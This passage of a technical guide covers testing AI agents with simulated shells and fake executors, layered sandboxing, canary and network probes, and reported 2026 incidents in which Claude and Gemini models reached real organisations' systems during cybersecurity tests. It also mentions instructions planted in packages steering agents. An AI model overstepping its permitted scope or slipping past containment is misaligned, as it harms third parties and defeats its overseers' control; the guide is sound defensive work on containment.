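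Strands Agents calls Strands Shell "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox". Its Kernel enforces a policy about files and addresses but does not protect against an attacker who finds a flaw in the engine. The developers consider the Kernel sufficient for a coding agent that works on a repository, a research agent with a restricted key, or an assistant that checks new code. They recommend running each shell inside a container or small virtual machine when an untrusted customer runs hostile code.

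That division works less well for agents that read text from strangers. A company may trust its coding agent, but an instruction planted in a downloaded package can lead the agent to write commands for an attacker. Someone testing whether a model attempts harmful acts invites such commands on purpose. Both cases belong in the same category as the hostile customer, regardless of the agent's usual job.

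gbash's developers draw the line by what is at stake. gbash is still alpha software, and they recommend containers or virtual machines for any production work that handles sensitive data. The two rules are compatible. A simulated shell alone is reasonable when the commands come from a trusted source and the machine holds nothing sensitive. If either condition fails, the shell should run in a container or virtual machine, in a process without the provider's key.

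### Scripts that run after the session

Like the git hooks described earlier, any script that a model writes in a fake shell can do harm later, when somebody runs it for real.

Suppose a model writes `clean.sh` to delete old build files, and after the session the developer copies the script into the project. The script contains `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`. The fake had a fixture that gave `BUILD_DIR` a value, but the variable is empty on the developer's machine, so the command targets the whole disk, as in the earlier `CACHE_DIR` example. The model need not have intended any harm, since it was relying on a variable that was set only in the fake.

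Simulated shells can hide faults in a script even though they interpret it. For example, if a script opens a file for writing through a symbolic link to a folder of originals, a real shell overwrites the original. Bashkit leaves it intact because it does not follow symbolic links.

Sometimes no person decides to run the script. Many projects have a build system that compiles the code, tests it and runs any commands in the project's configuration whenever someone uploads a change. Test runners can also run files that nobody named, as `pytest` does when it starts and loads any `conftest.py` in the test directory. If a model adds a few lines to that file in a fake shell and a developer uploads the changed project, the build system will run those lines, possibly with access to the passwords it uses to publish software.

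Files the model writes can even become part of the harness. just-bash has an option for writing to a real directory, and its developers warn users to keep that directory away from the installed package and other trusted code. Otherwise a model could change one of the simulated shell's own files, and the next session would load the changed version as ordinary code outside the simulation.

Testers who want to keep the model's files should export them as a list of changes and have someone read it, with particular attention to build configuration, hidden directories and files that the model made executable. The first real run should be in a container without production credentials, because a script from a fake shell is untested even if the fake reported success for every line.

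### What a passed test says about the production sandbox

A good result with a fake executor is not evidence that the product's sandbox is safe, because the test does not use that sandbox.

A fake executor might return "Permission denied" whenever the model tries to read `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores encrypted passwords. If the model tries twenty times, every attempt fails. The tester wrote the refusal, so these failures show only that the fake works. In production, the model's shell might run with administrator rights, and the first attempt would succeed.

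Simulated shells can produce the same error less visibly. just-bash includes a `Sandbox` class with the same interface as Vercel Sandbox, a service that provides real virtual machines, so a developer can write a test once and run it against either. A test might run `curl` with an outside address and pass if the command fails. In just-bash it passes because the default setup has no `curl`. A virtual machine may well have `curl` and an open connection, in which case the test would fail. The developer has to run the test on the virtual machine to learn how that machine behaves, which the shared interface makes easy.

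A fake executor can still help a team decide which barriers the production sandbox needs. If the log shows that a model often looks for keys in `~/.ssh`, the team should make sure that directory is absent from the sandbox, and test this in the sandbox itself.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that their test environments had connections they hadn't known about. In these environments, models tried to break into fictional targets using real machines rather than fake executors. The failures are still relevant to fake executors because the companies relied on a barrier they hadn't checked.

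The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had assumed that the test machines had no internet access, and told Claude so in its instructions. The machines did have live access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the environments. Neither company knew until the review in July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review found the first signs of the problem. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its suppliers. It wrote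 that checking every path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic announced further changes on August 31. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the changes cover containment, monitoring, rules for outside testers, and the models themselves, and 150 product engineers will move mainly to security work.

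Google's case was similar. On September 18 it confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular in May. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular explained that the tests used a fictional company whose name, through human error, matched a real internet domain, and that some of the environments had unintended internet access (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*). Irregular said it had fixed the known issues and added safeguards. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, confirmed that the testing partner had changed its processes (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*).

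Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Meta had a similar incident in Irregular's tests, but doesn't explain what Meta had assumed or what it changed afterwards.

The overlapping name is an easy mistake to repeat in a fixture. A fake `git remote -v` has to print some address, and an invented company name may belong to a real company. Names ending in `.internal` are a good choice because ICANN, which manages internet names, has reserved that ending for private networks, so nobody can register `git.northwind.internal` on the public internet. The ending `.test` is equally safe, but a model may take it as a sign that it is in a test.

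Telling Claude that it had no internet access did not stop it from reaching real systems, and may have made matters worse. Anthropic explains that the models assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise because they had been told that nothing else was reachable. A fake shell gives a model a similarly false picture of its surroundings with every reply. If the model also has a real web tool, it may mistake a real server for part of the simulation, so the tool could be more dangerous than in an ordinary session.

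Testers also cannot count on the model to stop by itself. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had mostly done what the test asked. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added to those audits a deliberately misconfigured task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. A fake executor would suit a simple version of this test, since the tester only has to see whether the model writes a command aimed at a forbidden system.

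Incidents of this kind can also happen when testers give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one such case, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. A check for unintended connections would have found nothing wrong, because the risk came from the decision to open the network.

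### A layered setup

A table of fixtures with a scripted model and no other tools needs little beyond the check that no process starts. A live model needs more protection, especially if it works in a simulated shell or has a second tool. Each layer below covers a failure that the others may miss:

| Layer | Failure it covers |
|---|---|
| Fake executor | The model writes a destructive shell command |
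| No real credentials | Code that bypasses the fake tries to log in to a real service |
| Blocked network | Code that bypasses the fake tries to reach an outside system |
| Container or virtual machine | Code that bypasses the fake, or breaks out of a simulated shell, tries to change the tester's files |
| Logs | Another layer fails and nobody notices |
| Harmless test command | Someone believes that a layer is in place when it is not |

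The harness has to reach a live model, which the network block would prevent. The tester can therefore keep the harness and its key outside the container and put only the simulated shell and the other tools inside, with no network. The harness and the tools exchange commands and results through a single narrow channel. A script that breaks out of the simulated shell is then still inside a container with no key and no network connection.

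Anthropic rates the strength of container isolation as "setup dependent". A container that can write to the tester's home directory, for example, protects none of the files there. A container should receive only a copy of the files that the test needs.

Logs should cover the network as well as the model's commands, because a program that bypasses the fake executor leaves no trace in the executor's own log. A person or an automated system also has to read the logs. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

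Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have been enough. Anthropic found the incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a person had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. An automatic alarm is far more reliable here, because in an environment that should have no internet access, a single connection to an outside address is already a sign of failure. The logs themselves need protection too. gbash's records of a session can include command arguments, which may contain passwords, so its developers offer a setting that removes common kinds of secret before anything is saved.

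The harmless test command checks whether the barriers work. It has to run inside the container without passing through the fake executor, since the fake would answer it from a fixture. This one tries to contact a server that belongs to the tester, for which `probe.example.org` is a placeholder:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
command -v curl > /dev/null || { echo "INVALID: no curl"; exit 2; }
if curl --silent --max-time 5 --output /dev/null \
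     http://probe.example.org/run-0417; then
    echo "OPEN: this machine can reach the internet"
    exit 1
fi
echo "No reply"
```

The first line of the test prevents a false pass, because a missing `curl` would otherwise look like a blocked network. The tester should also run the script on a machine with internet access, where it has to print "OPEN". If it prints "No reply" there, the server or the script is broken and the result from the container is invalid.

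A missing reply does not prove that the container cannot send data out. A firewall may block only the reply, so the tester should search the server's log for `run-0417`. The tester should also repeat the test with the server's numeric address. If the container has lost only the ability to look up names, a request that uses the server's name will fail even though direct connections still work. Name lookups may still work when direct connections are blocked, and they can carry small amounts of data to an outsider, so a lookup of the server's name should fail too.

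Similar probes work for the other layers. The tester can place a file called `canary-0417` in the real home directory, then search for that name inside the container. The search should find nothing. Listing the container's environment variables should show no real key. The attempted connection should appear in the network log, and if it doesn't, the log would miss a real one too.

The probes should run wherever the model's tools can run code, including plugin servers, and again after every change to the environment. They take a few seconds, so the harness can run them before each batch of tests and start the batch only if they all pass. When a supplier provides the environment, the company whose model is being tested should run the probes itself, even if the supplier has already done so.
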